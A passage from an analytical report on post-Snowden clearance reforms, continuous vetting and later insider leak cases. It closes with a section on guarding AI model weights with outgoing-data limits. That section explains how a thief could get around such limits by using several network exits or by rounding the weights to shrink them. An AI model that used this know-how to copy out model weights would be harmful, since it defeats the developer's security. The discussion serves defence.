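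A private company, U.S. Investigations Services (USIS), reinvestigated Snowden in 2011. After the leaks, Frank Montoya Jr., the government's top counterintelligence official, reviewed its work and concluded that it "did not present a comprehensive picture of Mr. Snowden", according to Government Executive's *Snowden’s Background Check Deemed Inadequate* (2013). USIS had not verified Snowden's earlier work for the CIA. ClearanceJobs (2013), a careers site for cleared workers, added that USIS had not looked into a security violation at the CIA or a trip to India that he had failed to report.

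The poor check may not have been an isolated case. Federal News Network reported that the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then ran most background checks, had been investigating USIS since late 2011. The inspector general was looking into an allegation that the company systematically did inadequate checks, according to The Week's *Edward Snowden and America's security-clearance vetting problem*.

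These were faults in one investigation, and a shorter interval would not have fixed them. The length of the interval became a political issue after 16 September 2013, when Aaron Alexis shot dead 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard and wounded four. Alexis, a contractor who worked on Secret-level computer systems, entered the building with a valid pass. According to Lincoln Daily News, he had received his clearance while in the Navy, and it helped him get the job. He had shown signs of mental illness, but Government Executive reported that nobody had taken preventive action.

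*Security From Within* (Department of Defense, 2013), an independent review for the Pentagon, recommended continuous evaluation and fewer Secret clearances. In March 2014 Chuck Hagel, the Secretary of Defense, agreed to replace the ten-year wait between reinvestigations with continuous evaluation. In a memo (Department of Defense, 2014), he called for pilots covering people overdue for reinvestigation and people whose work might carry significant risk, such as privileged users. President Obama had also ordered a 120-day review of clearances across the government, which produced 13 recommendations. The Navy Yard shooting seems to have done more than the leaks to get continuous evaluation adopted.

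Record checks might have missed Alexis too, because signs of mental illness often leave no record that a security office can search. He had a gun-related arrest in Seattle, but the House Oversight Committee's *Slipping Through the Cracks* (2014) found that Seattle's police were among 450 departments that the government had listed as giving clearance investigators little or no information.

### From enrolment to a decision

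The Office of the Director of National Intelligence set the rules for continuous evaluation in *Security Executive Agent Directive 6* (2018). The agency that sponsors a person's clearance enrols them in its own system or another agency's. It must explain continuous evaluation in their initial and annual security training, and stop the checks when they leave.

The software uses his identifying details, such as his Social Security number, to search government and commercial databases. By 2013 ACES drew on more than 40 of them. The records that ACES and its early tests searched included:

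- arrests and court cases
- credit reports, bankruptcies and overdue child support
- cash transactions above $10,000, and banks' reports of suspicious activity
- foreign travel
- immigration records and military discharges

The term "continuous evaluation" slightly overstates how often the checks run. According to the U.S. Army, the Defense Department repeats some daily and others monthly, quarterly or once a year.

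The software then applies "business rules", which set how serious a record must be to trigger an alert. An agency might, for example, ignore a late credit card payment but flag $30,000 of unpaid debt (an invented threshold).

Next, a person has to establish whether the record belongs to the right individual. The directive requires "reasonably exhaustive efforts" to confirm this when the information could lead to someone losing his clearance. The sponsoring agency decides whether the matter is serious enough to investigate further, perhaps by interviewing the clearance holder. He may have already reported the debt, or an identity thief may have run it up.

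If the concern remains, officials called adjudicators weigh it against the same guidelines they use for new applicants. They can leave the clearance unchanged, attach conditions or revoke it. The agency must also share relevant security concerns with other officials who need them, including insider threat staff, who can then see a person's debt alongside the record of what that person copied at work.

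### What the pilots found

The share of people flagged in the ACES pilots varied a great deal, as figures from Herbig and colleagues show.

| Pilot | People checked | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, second batch, 2002 | 9,700 | 9.3% |
| Seven Defense Department clearance offices, 2004–05 | 12,710 | 3% |
| Department of Homeland Security, 2007–08 | 6,395 | 4.3% |
| Army, 2012–13 | 4,000 | about 22% |

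Much of this variation probably reflects the rules and sources used rather than the honesty of the people checked. Most of the adjudicators surveyed in the Air Force pilot complained that the system flagged too many minor problems. When the researchers raised its financial thresholds, the share of people flagged fell to roughly 5 percent, with no change in anyone's behaviour. The Army pilot also searched social media and a commercial database of public records.

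The 2004–05 test gives the best idea of how useful an alert was. Adjudicators found something new in 81 percent of the flagged cases and took some action in 23 percent, or about 7 actions for every 1,000 people checked.

The Army's 22 percent became the best-known result. ClearanceJobs (2014) described a pilot of 3,370 people, apparently the same one, in which 21.7 percent had "unreported derogatory information" and 3 percent had their clearances suspended or revoked. Herbig and colleagues describe the 22 percent more cautiously, as cases with "security flags". They report that about 5 percent of cases led to special investigations and that 35 clearances, fewer than 1 in 100, had been revoked by May 2013. The 3 percent may be higher because it includes suspensions that the Army later lifted, or cases after May 2013. These figures do not show that a fifth of the Army's cleared staff were hiding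 something serious.

The Defense Department then enrolled far more people. Aftergood (2015), in *Insider Threat Program Advances, Slowly*, reported a demonstration on about 100,000 people, and by September 2017 the pilot covered 500,000. It had led to 48 clearance revocations, according to ClearanceJobs (2017). Federal News Network reported that, among those with Secret clearances, the problems came to light an average of six years and four months before the next reinvestigation was due.

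This is good evidence that continuous evaluation finds problems earlier. But 48 in 500,000 is about 1 in 10,000, while the Army had revoked nearly 1 in 100 clearances. The larger pilot may have used stricter thresholds, and many of its cases may still have been open. Both figures count people with disqualifying problems of any kind, most of whom would never have leaked anything. No spy or leaker appears in the published pilot results, though the Army used ACES in some internal investigations and kept those results secret.

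### From supplement to replacement

Directive 6, which took effect in January 2018, said that continuous evaluation "supplements" but does not replace periodic reinvestigation. Two months later the Performance Accountability Council, an interagency group of senior officials that oversees vetting, began a broader reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0. According to the website of DCSA, the Pentagon agency that does most background investigations, the Director of National Intelligence and the acting head of OPM set out in January 2021 how agencies would move from periodic reinvestigations to continuous vetting.

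Continuous vetting combines the automated checks with information from the person's own agency and with investigations triggered by a date or an event. Cleared people still update their personal history form every five years.

The Defense Department had enrolled all its national security staff in an early version of the program by October 2021. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025) announced that the whole government had done the same. According to Defense One, though, two members of Congress had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) a month before the report to look at the program because they feared some of these staff were not getting every required check.

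Being enrolled in continuous vetting does not mean getting the full set of checks. The vetting has three stages, numbered 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0. National security staff are at 1.5 and should reach 2.0 in fiscal year 2028, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. Agencies had already almost stopped asking for them, scheduling 7,716 in the first three months of 2025 and 73 in the spring of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) for April to June.

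Enrolment has been slower among "public trust" staff, who could damage confidence in the government but don't affect national security. In January 2025 the council expected to enrol all of them by October, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce*, but only 27 percent were enrolled at the end of September 2025. By June 2026 the figure was 54 percent, compared with 78 percent across the whole workforce, and the council does not expect to reach everyone until September 2028. Because reinvestigations have ended, many public trust staff apparently now have neither kind of check, which is a worse gap than the one the reform was meant to close.

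Replacing reinvestigations also means missing some problems among people who are fully enrolled. In a 2012 pilot on 2,494 contractors, the electronic method found problems in 78 percent of cases and the traditional investigation in 78.7 percent. The electronic method found 35 cases that the traditional investigation missed, but it missed 23 that the investigators found. It also included an interview and local police checks, so the result does not show that databases alone are as good.

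Among the initial investigations and reinvestigations in the Homeland Security pilot, the database checks in ACES raised no flag for 30 people with known problems. An interview with the person concerned was the only source for 16 of the problems. None of the 30 lost their eligibility, so the misses were probably minor.

### The late computer system

Continuous vetting is supposed to run on the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), a computer system that the Defense Department began building in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), GAO testimony to Congress, describes repeated missed deadlines and a pause in 2024 to rethink the plan. By then the department had spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the older systems it was meant to replace. The department expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031.

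The department now aims to finish development by September 2027. The GAO considered the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule, because DCSA had not identified which tasks would delay the whole project if they ran late. The end date for Trusted Workforce 2.0 has moved from September 2026 to September 2028, partly because of NBIS. In the meantime, the checks run on old systems, and a third of the agencies the GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted continuous vetting.

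More enrolment has also meant more alerts. The number needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025, according to Czyz. In the spring of 2026, DCSA's backlog of alerts awaiting further investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000. Most alerts probably concern small matters. The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 in one recent quarter and rated 92 percent as low risk and 2 percent as high risk, according to *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026). The department must count alerts differently from DCSA to reach that total. Even so, 2 percent of it is about 10,000 high-risk alerts.

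There is less evidence that continuous vetting works than one would expect for a program of this size. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) for January to March claimed that the reform had "substantially improved" the government's ability to find and resolve problems, but rated the council's own management of risk "Poor" because agencies were adopting the changes too slowly. The council gave itself the same rating in the next quarter. Its quarterly figures show that many alerts contain previously unreported information, but not how many alerts led to a revocation.

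An earlier GAO review found that the intelligence director's office had required agencies to enrol people in continuous evaluation without assessing how well it worked. GAO (2025) found that more than 60 percent of the clearance data it reviewed was unreliable, so a good assessment would be hard to do now. Directive 6 makes the National Counterintelligence and Security Center responsible for checking agencies' systems, but the center has been losing staff.

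### Would it have flagged Snowden?

Continuous evaluation would have been most likely to flag Snowden in 2009, when the NSA missed the CIA's late entry about him in the shared clearance database. A system that rechecked the database every month would have found the entry three years before he copied anything, and the NSA might well have denied him access, as the CIA later did. Directive 6 now also requires an agency that has information that could lead to the loss of a person's clearance to share it with other agencies that have a direct interest in that person.

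Snowden's India trip is a weaker possibility. Customs records might have revealed it, but only if he entered or left the United States on the trip, and failing to report it would more likely have led to a conversation than to the loss of his clearance.

Continuous record checks would probably have found nothing while Snowden was copying files. Public accounts mention no arrests or serious debts. His quarrel with a manager took place over email, which record checks don't cover. His flight to Hong Kong created a travel record, but he already had the files with him.

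This weakness goes back to the program's origins, when the Pentagon's researchers started with financial records because money had been the usual motive of American spies in the preceding decade. Searches for debt and unexplained cash are suited to detecting someone like Ames, but a person who comes to believe that his agency is doing wrong may pay his bills on time and have no criminal record. The threat of an unexpected check would not have deterred Snowden much either, since he was about to give up his job and leave the country.

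The Army's pilot program searched social media, which might sometimes reveal a change in a person's beliefs. But many government employees dislike some government policy, so an agency that treated political opinions as warning signs would flag thousands of loyal people and give the rest a reason to keep quiet.

Snowden's former CIA supervisors probably knew the most about his record. A competent reinvestigation in 2011 would have included interviews with them, which a database check does not. Under continuous vetting, investigators still conduct such interviews, but only when an alert, a form or some other event prompts one. For this kind of insider, the government may have given up the more useful check, although its investigators had often done it badly.

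### Privacy and fairness

Continuous evaluation searches the private affairs of millions of people, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. The government says these people hold positions of trust, know about the checks and can expect limits on them. Directive 6 allows checks only on enrolled people, and requires agencies to delete information about anyone else unless it bears on a security decision or the law requires them to keep it. This exception can cover information about an enrolled person's spouse, because married couples often share debts.

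The checks can also be unfair to the people they cover. An arrest does not prove guilt, and databases mix up people with similar names. Debt is much easier to detect than bad judgment, so someone with savings can make the same mistakes as a poorer colleague without being flagged. Directive 6 forbids agencies from acting against anyone solely on unverified information, and people who lose their clearances can ask for a review under existing rules.

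But an alert can harm someone before anyone makes a decision. LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor MANTECH, told a government advisory committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new jobs. Such employees have no adverse decision to appeal. Coleman asked DCSA to publish expected processing times and to involve companies' own security officers, which seems reasonable, since DCSA says it has trouble reaching some of the people concerned.

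Errors may also be hard to correct. In January 2026 the Army published a notice in the Federal Register that allows more sharing of its personnel security records outside the Defense Department. According to PolicyRisk's *Army Updates Privacy Rules for Security Clearance Records System*, the department has limited people's right to see or contest these records by exempting them from parts of the Privacy Act. The Army keeps files containing derogatory information for 25 years.

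In 2015 hackers compromised vetting files on more than 22 million people at OPM, which is why the Defense Department took over the computer systems and started building NBIS. Biometric Update reported that a 2024 GAO review found NBIS and the older systems still lacked some required privacy and security controls. The department has since acted on 13 recommendations, and the GAO is checking whether the fixes work. A foreign intelligence service that broke in again could look up which cleared Americans were in debt and try to recruit them.

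## Later leaks as a test of the reforms

Nobody has publicly identified an NSA system administrator who repeated Snowden's mass copying after 2013. But people with clearances have continued to take secrets out of secure buildings, both at the NSA and at other agencies under the same government-wide rules. Court records describe how several of them did it.

The table lists nine people. Harold Martin and Nghia Pho began before Snowden's disclosures, and the others began afterwards. A jury convicted Joshua Schulte. Martin, Pho, Reality Winner, Jack Teixeira, Jareh Dalke and Nathan Laatsch pleaded guilty. Prosecutors have charged Aurelio Perez-Lugones and Ian Brinksman, but neither has been convicted, so their entries describe allegations.

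| Person | Job and access | When material left | How it left | Control that should have applied | How investigators found the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harold Martin | Contractor on secret projects at the NSA and other agencies | Late 1990s to 2016 | Paper and digital files taken home | Inspections at exits, control of removable media | Twitter messages that the FBI linked to him |
| Nghia Pho | Developer in an NSA hacking unit | 2010 to 2015 | Paper and digital files taken home | Inspections at exits, control of removable media | Reportedly, a warning from Israel |
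| Joshua Schulte | CIA developer with administrator privileges | Spring 2016 | Copied from a development network | Activity monitoring, individual passwords, control of removable media | WikiLeaks published the files |
| Reality Winner | NSA contractor in Georgia with a Top Secret clearance | May 2017 | Printed report | Need-to-know limits, control of printing | A news outlet showed the document to the NSA, which checked its print records |
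| Jack Teixeira | Air National Guard technician on Top Secret networks | 2022 to 2023 | Notes and printed documents | Supervision, reporting, control of printing | The documents spread online |
| Jareh Dalke | NSA information security designer | June 2022 | Printed documents | Control of printing, inspections at exits | He offered them to an undercover FBI employee |
| Nathan Laatsch | IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider threat division | April and May 2025 | Handwritten notes | Inspections at exits, oversight of monitoring staff | The FBI learned that he had emailed an offer to a foreign government |
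| Aurelio Perez-Lugones (charged) | Contractor, system engineer and IT specialist | October 2025 to January 2026 | Printed or copied reports | Need-to-know limits, control of printing | Investigators saw him printing reports at work |
| Ian Brinksman (charged) | Contractor, systems-integration developer | 2026 | Contents of reports passed to his girlfriend | Need-to-know limits | Published articles, then access logs and badge records |

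The public record of the seven proven cases shows no internal control stopping the person before material left. That is partly because such a list has to rely on public records. If a guard catches an employee leaving with a secret folder, the employee may just lose his job, and no court record will mention it.

### Thefts already under way in 2013

Martin worked for at least seven contractors and was assigned to several agencies, according to the Justice Department's *Former Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Federal Charge of Willful Retention*. He took classified papers and digital files home for about two decades, and FBI agents found them in his house and car in August 2016. Officials called this perhaps the biggest breach of classified information on record, but they never found proof that he had shared any of it, according to Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge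 theft of classified U.S. data* (2019). He was sentenced to nine years in prison.

Top Secret clearances came up for reinvestigation every five years, so investigators under the older vetting system should have had about four chances to notice Martin. His employers had less of a duty to notice him, because the May 2016 rule on insider threat programs gave contractors until the end of November, three months after his arrest, to set one up.

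Pho wrote software for Tailored Access Operations, the NSA unit that broke into foreign computer networks. He took home what the Justice Department's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 5 Years in Federal Prison* calls "massive troves" of classified material. His home computer ran antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company, and Russian hackers reportedly used it to find the NSA's files there. Israeli intelligence, which had broken into Kaspersky's network, reportedly saw this and warned the United States. SecurityWeek's *Ex-NSA Hacker Sentenced to Jail Over Kaspersky Leak* attributes the US government's ban on Kaspersky software to his case.

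Pho said he wanted to work on the files at home and earn a better performance review. If that is true, he was not a spy or a leaker, but the damage was much the same as if he had been.

Both men had started taking material years before the reforms, so their cases are weak evidence about whether the reforms prevent new thefts, but better evidence about whether they uncovered old ones. Pho kept taking material home until March 2015, 21 months after the NSA began its forty measures. In that time the NSA recounted its data transfer agents and sorted its administrators into tiers, but neither measure would have affected a developer who walked out with files. Inspections at the exits might have, but the Pentagon's second audit indicated that the NSA was doing fewer of them.

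### The CIA's stolen hacking tools

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. According to the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an employee had stolen them in the spring of 2016, along with much other data. The task force put the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It could not narrow that range because nobody had been monitoring users on the network where the tools were kept.

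The theft came nearly three years after Snowden's, as IOL's *CIA unit that developed hacking tools failed to secure own systems* pointed out, but many of the weaknesses were the same. Users shared administrator passwords, and old data stayed available indefinitely. The CIA had no effective controls on removable media and had not separated most of its sensitive cyber weapons from staff who worked on other things.

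Schulte, a developer on the network, is the closest later parallel to Snowden, because he used an administrator's powers. According to prosecutors, he kept a hidden administrator session open after colleagues had revoked his privileges, used it to copy backups of the whole archive, and then deleted logs to hide what he had done. Agencies were supposed to have put such logs out of administrators' reach by the end of 2014. If the CIA had done this on Schulte's network, he could still have copied the files but would have had much more trouble hiding the copying.

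The task force acknowledged that the network had met every CIA requirement at the time. The government's 2012 standards required agencies to monitor activity on classified networks, but the CIA's own rules did not require monitoring on "mission systems", which individual units built and ran for their own work, outside the central computer staff's control.

The CIA had also defined privileged users too narrowly. It gave them frequent security reviews and training, but it counted only those on its main office network, which excluded administrators of mission systems and developers of the hacking tools. Any count of the agency's privileged users would therefore have left out some of the people who could do the most harm.

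The task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the archive's "Gold" folder, which held the finished versions of the tools and their source code. The folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to copy. WikiLeaks had also published older versions of tools, although newer ones in the folder would have been easier to exploit. This evidence is indirect, and the task force admitted to making "educated assumptions" about the extent of the loss, but it is a rare public sign that a control worked during a breach.

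The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, about a year later. If the thief had given the files to a foreign government instead, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It said the same would be true of most data on the agency's mission systems.

Poor controls also made the case harder to prosecute. Schulte's lawyers argued that security was so bad that hundreds of people might have had access to the same material, according to ITPro's *CIA Vault 7 leak blamed on "woefully lax" attitude to cyber security*. The first jury could not agree on the main charges, and a second convicted him in 2022. Tamper-proof logs help convict the thief and protect innocent colleagues.

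### Printing at the NSA

Reality Winner began work as a contractor at an NSA site in Georgia on about 13 February 2017. According to the FBI (2017), she printed an intelligence report on about 9 May, four days after the government published it internally, and sent it to a news outlet a few days later. She later admitted that she had no need to know its contents.

The outlet contacted the NSA on 30 May about a planned story and showed it the report. The pages looked folded, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. The NSA checked who had opened the report and found that six people had printed it, according to the FBI's *Affidavit in support of arrest of Reality Leigh Winner* (2017). Winner was one of them, and her work computer showed emails to the outlet about a podcast transcript, which were unrelated to the leak.

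The journalists also revealed a lot about where the document came from. BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept* reports that a reporter, trying to verify the document, sent a picture of it to another contractor and mentioned that it was postmarked Augusta, Georgia. That contractor told the NSA. The FBI arrested Winner on 3 June.

The NSA's records worked well for identifying the leaker, but the document had been outside the building for three weeks by the time the NSA started looking. An alert would probably not have stopped her, because thousands of honest employees print a single report on an ordinary day. A stricter limit on who could open the report would have had a better chance. The NSA had built its data tags to set such limits, so either the tags didn't cover this report or they allowed her to read it.

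Jareh Dalke used the same method five years later. He worked at the NSA as an information systems security designer from 6 June to 1 July 2022, according to the Justice Department's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 21 Years in Prison*. The Moscow Times' *Ex-NSA Employee Who Tried Spying for Russia Sentenced to 21 Years* (2025) reports that he printed Top Secret documents during that time, then quit, citing family problems. He offered to sell the documents for $85,000 to someone he thought was a Russian agent but who worked for the FBI.

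The government prevented the harm in the sense that the FBI kept the documents from reaching Russia. But a new employee had still been able to print them and take them out of the building, even though the NSA had spent nine years tightening control over removable media. The agency's own inspectors criticised its control of printing the same year.

Winner had been in her job for 12 weeks when she printed the report, and Dalke for less than four. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that an agency could require a second person to release anything employees print from a Top Secret network during perhaps their first six months. Few new staff would need to print much, and the check would cost far less than one covering everybody.

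### Warnings about Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira was a junior airman who helped keep computer networks running for an intelligence unit on Cape Cod. In 2022 and 2023 he posted classified information, much of it about the war in Ukraine, to groups on the chat service Discord. At first he typed out the information, but later he took printed documents home and photographed them. The Air Force learned of the leak in April 2023, after the pictures had spread to other sites.

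According to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit*, the inspector general found that people from Teixeira's immediate supervisors up to the wing's leadership had information about as many as four separate incidents involving him. In one, someone saw him copying material from a Top Secret website onto a Post-it note. A colleague confronted him, but nobody established what the note said.

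A smaller group knew more and deliberately did not report all of it, because they feared that security officials might "overreact". The inspector general thought that if any of them had reported everything, security staff would probably have restricted Teixeira's access and the leak would have ended several months sooner. He found no evidence that the supervisors knew Teixeira was leaking the information.

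The inspector general also criticised how the unit worked at night, when a few people looked after the site, sometimes alone for hours, and nobody controlled what they printed. The unit had encouraged its technical staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. This made need-to-know less clear, because a sergeant would find it hard to explain why a technician who was welcome at a briefing shouldn't read the report.

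The Teixeira case is evidence against relying mainly on better software. The people around him had the relevant facts months before his arrest. They didn't pass them on to the government-wide program that existed to collect such facts, because they expected it to treat a colleague harshly. An agency that wants more reports may need to show its staff that most reports lead only to a conversation.

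But it is easy to judge his supervisors too harshly. Young technicians in intelligence units are often curious about intelligence, and the inspector general reviewed the case already knowing about the leak. Failing to report him after two warnings about the same behaviour is harder to excuse, and by the third or fourth, someone should have called the security office, whatever they thought of the behaviour.

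The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and relieved the wing's commander, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). It also took the intelligence group off its mission. Punishing people who fail to report gives others a reason to report, but it also gives anyone who has already kept quiet a reason to stay quiet.

### An insider in the insider threat division

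Nathan Laatsch's job at the Defense Intelligence Agency was to help monitor his colleagues. *Spy-catcher saw "stupid" tech errors others made* (Anderson, 2025) reports that he worked on "enabling user monitoring", including of employees under secret investigation. He knew what the software recorded and what had exposed other people.

So in April 2025 he copied classified information by hand at his workstation, and later left a thumb drive of documents containing it in a park in northern Virginia (Gokmen, 2026, *Ex-US government official pleads guilty to sharing classified info*). In May he copied more and hid the notes in his clothing. If he typed up his notes at home, as seems likely, he never had to connect the thumb drive to a classified computer, and no control on USB ports could have stopped him.

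The FBI found Laatsch because of an email he wrote to a friendly foreign government in March 2025. In it, he condemned the Trump administration and offered secrets, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. The FBI learned of the offer and had an undercover agent reply. Laatsch pleaded guilty in August 2026, and a judge is due to sentence him in January 2027.

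No public evidence suggests that the agency's monitoring raised the alarm, although it might have helped the FBI once the bureau knew whom to watch. Debt and arrest checks would also have been of little use. He told the undercover agent that he did not need "material compensation" and was interested in citizenship. Like Snowden, he acted at least partly out of political conviction.

The controls did not stop Laatsch, but they may have forced him into a slow method. A person can copy only a few pages an hour by hand, so someone who avoids the computer controls this way takes hundreds of thousands of times less than Snowden did. However, Laatsch knew which pages to choose, and even a few can name a source or describe a weapon.

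### Two contractors charged in 2026

Perez-Lugones had worked as a system engineer and IT specialist for a government contractor since at least 2002. In *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention*, the Justice Department alleges that he repeatedly opened classified reports, printed or copied them, and took them out of a secure facility. He then allegedly passed the information to a Washington Post reporter, who used it in at least five articles.

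The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pentagon Contractor Indicted for Leaking Classified Info to the Washington Post* reports Justice Department allegations that the contractor searched databases without authorisation, pasted screenshots of reports into Word documents, and removed his name from the headers of printed pages. He seems to have expected the agency to check its print records. Cole, Polantz and Voytek (2026) report in *Justice Department charges ex-government contractor with leaking to Washington Post reporter* that he also told the reporter he was "going quiet for a bit" to see whether anyone asked questions.

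If the messages are genuine, the possibility of monitoring made him cautious but did not stop him. The FBI arrested him on 8 January 2026, about ten weeks after the alleged messages to the reporter began.

The FBI arrested Brinksman on 23 October 2026 and accused him of passing intelligence reports to his girlfriend, who publishes a newsletter. An agent's affidavit cites database access logs and badge records, according to Khaleej Times' *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend's Substack* (2026). Investigators say that at least five times in 2026, the newsletter published information matching classified reports. A Justice Department official said Brinksman had "reached far outside his own duties" to get the reports, according to Townhall's *FBI Arrests Government Contractor Over Alleged Leaks of Classified Defense Information* (2026).

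If both sets of charges are true, the agencies' systems still let technical contractors open reports unrelated to their work more than twelve years after the Snowden disclosures. The agencies kept records of this access, and those records will probably be important evidence at any trial.

### What a list of leaks can prove

Dalke's case shows that someone could carry printed Top Secret documents out of the NSA in June 2022. One case can't show how many employees could have done the same, or whether the NSA has since fixed the problem.

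It is tempting to count the cases and ask whether the number has gone down. The count depends on three things that nobody outside the government knows. Let *N* be the number of people who try to steal secrets, *p* the share whom the controls prevent, and *q* the share of the successful thieves whom investigators find and publicly charge. The number of public cases is then

*N*(1 − *p*)*q*

The table shows how badly this can mislead. All its figures are invented.

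| Situation (invented figures) | Attempts | Prevented | Successful thefts | Found and charged | Public cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reforms | 20 | 20% | 16 | 25% | 4 |
| Better prevention and better detection | 20 | 60% | 8 | 50% | 4 |
| Same prevention, worse detection | 20 | 20% | 16 | 12.5% | 2 |

In the second row, the reforms halve the number of successful thefts, but the public sees no change. In the third row, the reforms prevent no thefts, but detection gets worse, so the number of known cases falls by half. Someone who judged the reforms by the headlines would prefer the third agency to the second.

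Deterrence makes it even harder to judge the reforms by later leaks, because it reduces the number of cases to examine. An employee who considers copying files but decides against it leaves no trace, even though that decision may be the reforms' greatest success.

With so few cases, chance could also explain a decline. If an agency could expect four public cases a decade, it would have a 24 percent chance of seeing two or fewer in the next decade even if nothing changed, assuming the cases are independent. So a fall from four to two would be poor evidence of improvement.

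Recent cases also appear to show faster detection, but the only thefts from 2025 that can be known by 2026 are the ones investigators found quickly. Martin took material home for two decades and Pho for about five years, while the FBI arrested Laatsch about two months after learning of his offer. A theft that began in 2025 and went undetected for as long as Martin's might not be discovered until the 2040s.

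The number of cases also depends on how hard the government looks for leakers and what it chooses to prosecute. In January 2026 the FBI searched the home of the reporter in the Perez-Lugones case and took her devices, which Cole and colleagues describe as exceedingly rare. A government that pursues leaks to journalists this aggressively will probably charge more people even if the number of leaks stays the same. But prosecutors may drop a case when a trial would reveal more secrets. Some people never face charges, including the civilian who lent Snowden his certificate, who lost his clearance and resigned.

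The nine cases also leave out at least one known case, that of Asif Rahman, a CIA employee charged in November 2024 with leaking documents about a planned Israeli attack on Iran (Iran Front Page, *US Charges CIA Official With Leaking Document On Israeli Attack On Iran*). Some leaks have no known culprit. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools, and the government has not said publicly whether an insider took them.

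No agency publishes a rate of theft per cleared person, and outsiders can't calculate one. The public cases involve a tiny share of the millions of people with clearances, but the true number of thefts could be several times higher. An average also wouldn't mean much, since most of these people could never access what Schulte or Snowden could.

The methods used to remove material are more informative than the number of cases. At least five of the seven people with proven cases carried out paper, printed or handwritten, while the best-known NSA reforms targeted computers, server rooms and USB drives. The only known thefts that began at the NSA after 2013, by Winner and Dalke, were both far smaller than Snowden's. This is consistent with the reforms having made bulk copying harder, but two cases are weak evidence, and a bulk theft could have gone undiscovered.

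Agencies could get much better evidence by testing themselves. An agency could authorise trusted staff to try to remove harmless marked files, without warning the guards or the analysts, and record how many succeed. If 10 of 50 testers got out with the files, the agency would know that roughly a fifth of such attempts work, and it could repeat the test a year later. The testers would not behave quite like real thieves, who have more to lose and more time to plan. But the agency would have a record of the testers' failures, which it does not have for real thieves who gave up or whom a guard turned back.

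## Restricting who can copy model weights at AI developers

Most people caught taking secrets since Snowden carried them out on paper, which would not work for stealing a large AI model. A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it responds, and the files for a leading model take up terabytes. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it and can remove the developer's safeguards.

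Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but may be able to work it out from the weights. By 2024 at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly.

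### Large weights and small secrets

A single classified report can do damage, but a tenth of a model's weights is close to worthless because every answer depends on numbers from throughout the files. A thief therefore needs a nearly complete copy, and a developer can slow the theft by limiting how fast data leaves its network. At 10 megabits per second, sending a terabyte takes a little over nine days.

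The table shows the same limit applied to other things a thief might want. The sizes are illustrative, except for the two CIA figures, which are the agency's lowest and highest estimates of what it lost in 2016.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty lines of code | 1 kilobyte | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| A long report with pictures | 10 megabytes | 8 seconds |
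| CIA files, lowest estimate | 180 gigabytes | 40 hours |
| Model weights, rounded to a quarter of their size | 250 gigabytes | 2.3 days |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 9.3 days |
| CIA files, highest estimate | 34 terabytes | 315 days |

Customers can still use a model behind a limit on outgoing data, because text takes up little space. If a group of servers produced 100,000 words a second at six characters each (invented figures), it would send out only 4.8 megabits per second.

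The limit has to cover all the exits together, because a thief who can use ten exits, each with its own limit, needs less than a day. He can also shrink the files first by rounding the weights, which often reduces a model's ability only slightly. Copying at a hundredth of the limit would attract less attention, but it would take two and a half years, and the model would be out of date by then.

The developer's own transfers are harder to restrict. A company that runs its model in other firms' data centres has to send the weights there, and probably can't wait nine days each time. The routes to those data centres need a much higher limit, so they also need the closest monitoring.

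Limits on outgoing data do almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets, the techniques that make models more capable or cheaper to train. Such a secret can be just a couple of lines of code, as Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group that works on protecting AI from the most capable states, noted in the 2025 talk *Security*. Staff also discuss these techniques all day. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology, according to the 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

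A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines these secrets separately. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, someone who stole two years' worth of techniques would need only an eighth as much computing power. The study also identifies 44 ways for secrets to leak, including casual conversations, conference talks and screens that other people can see.

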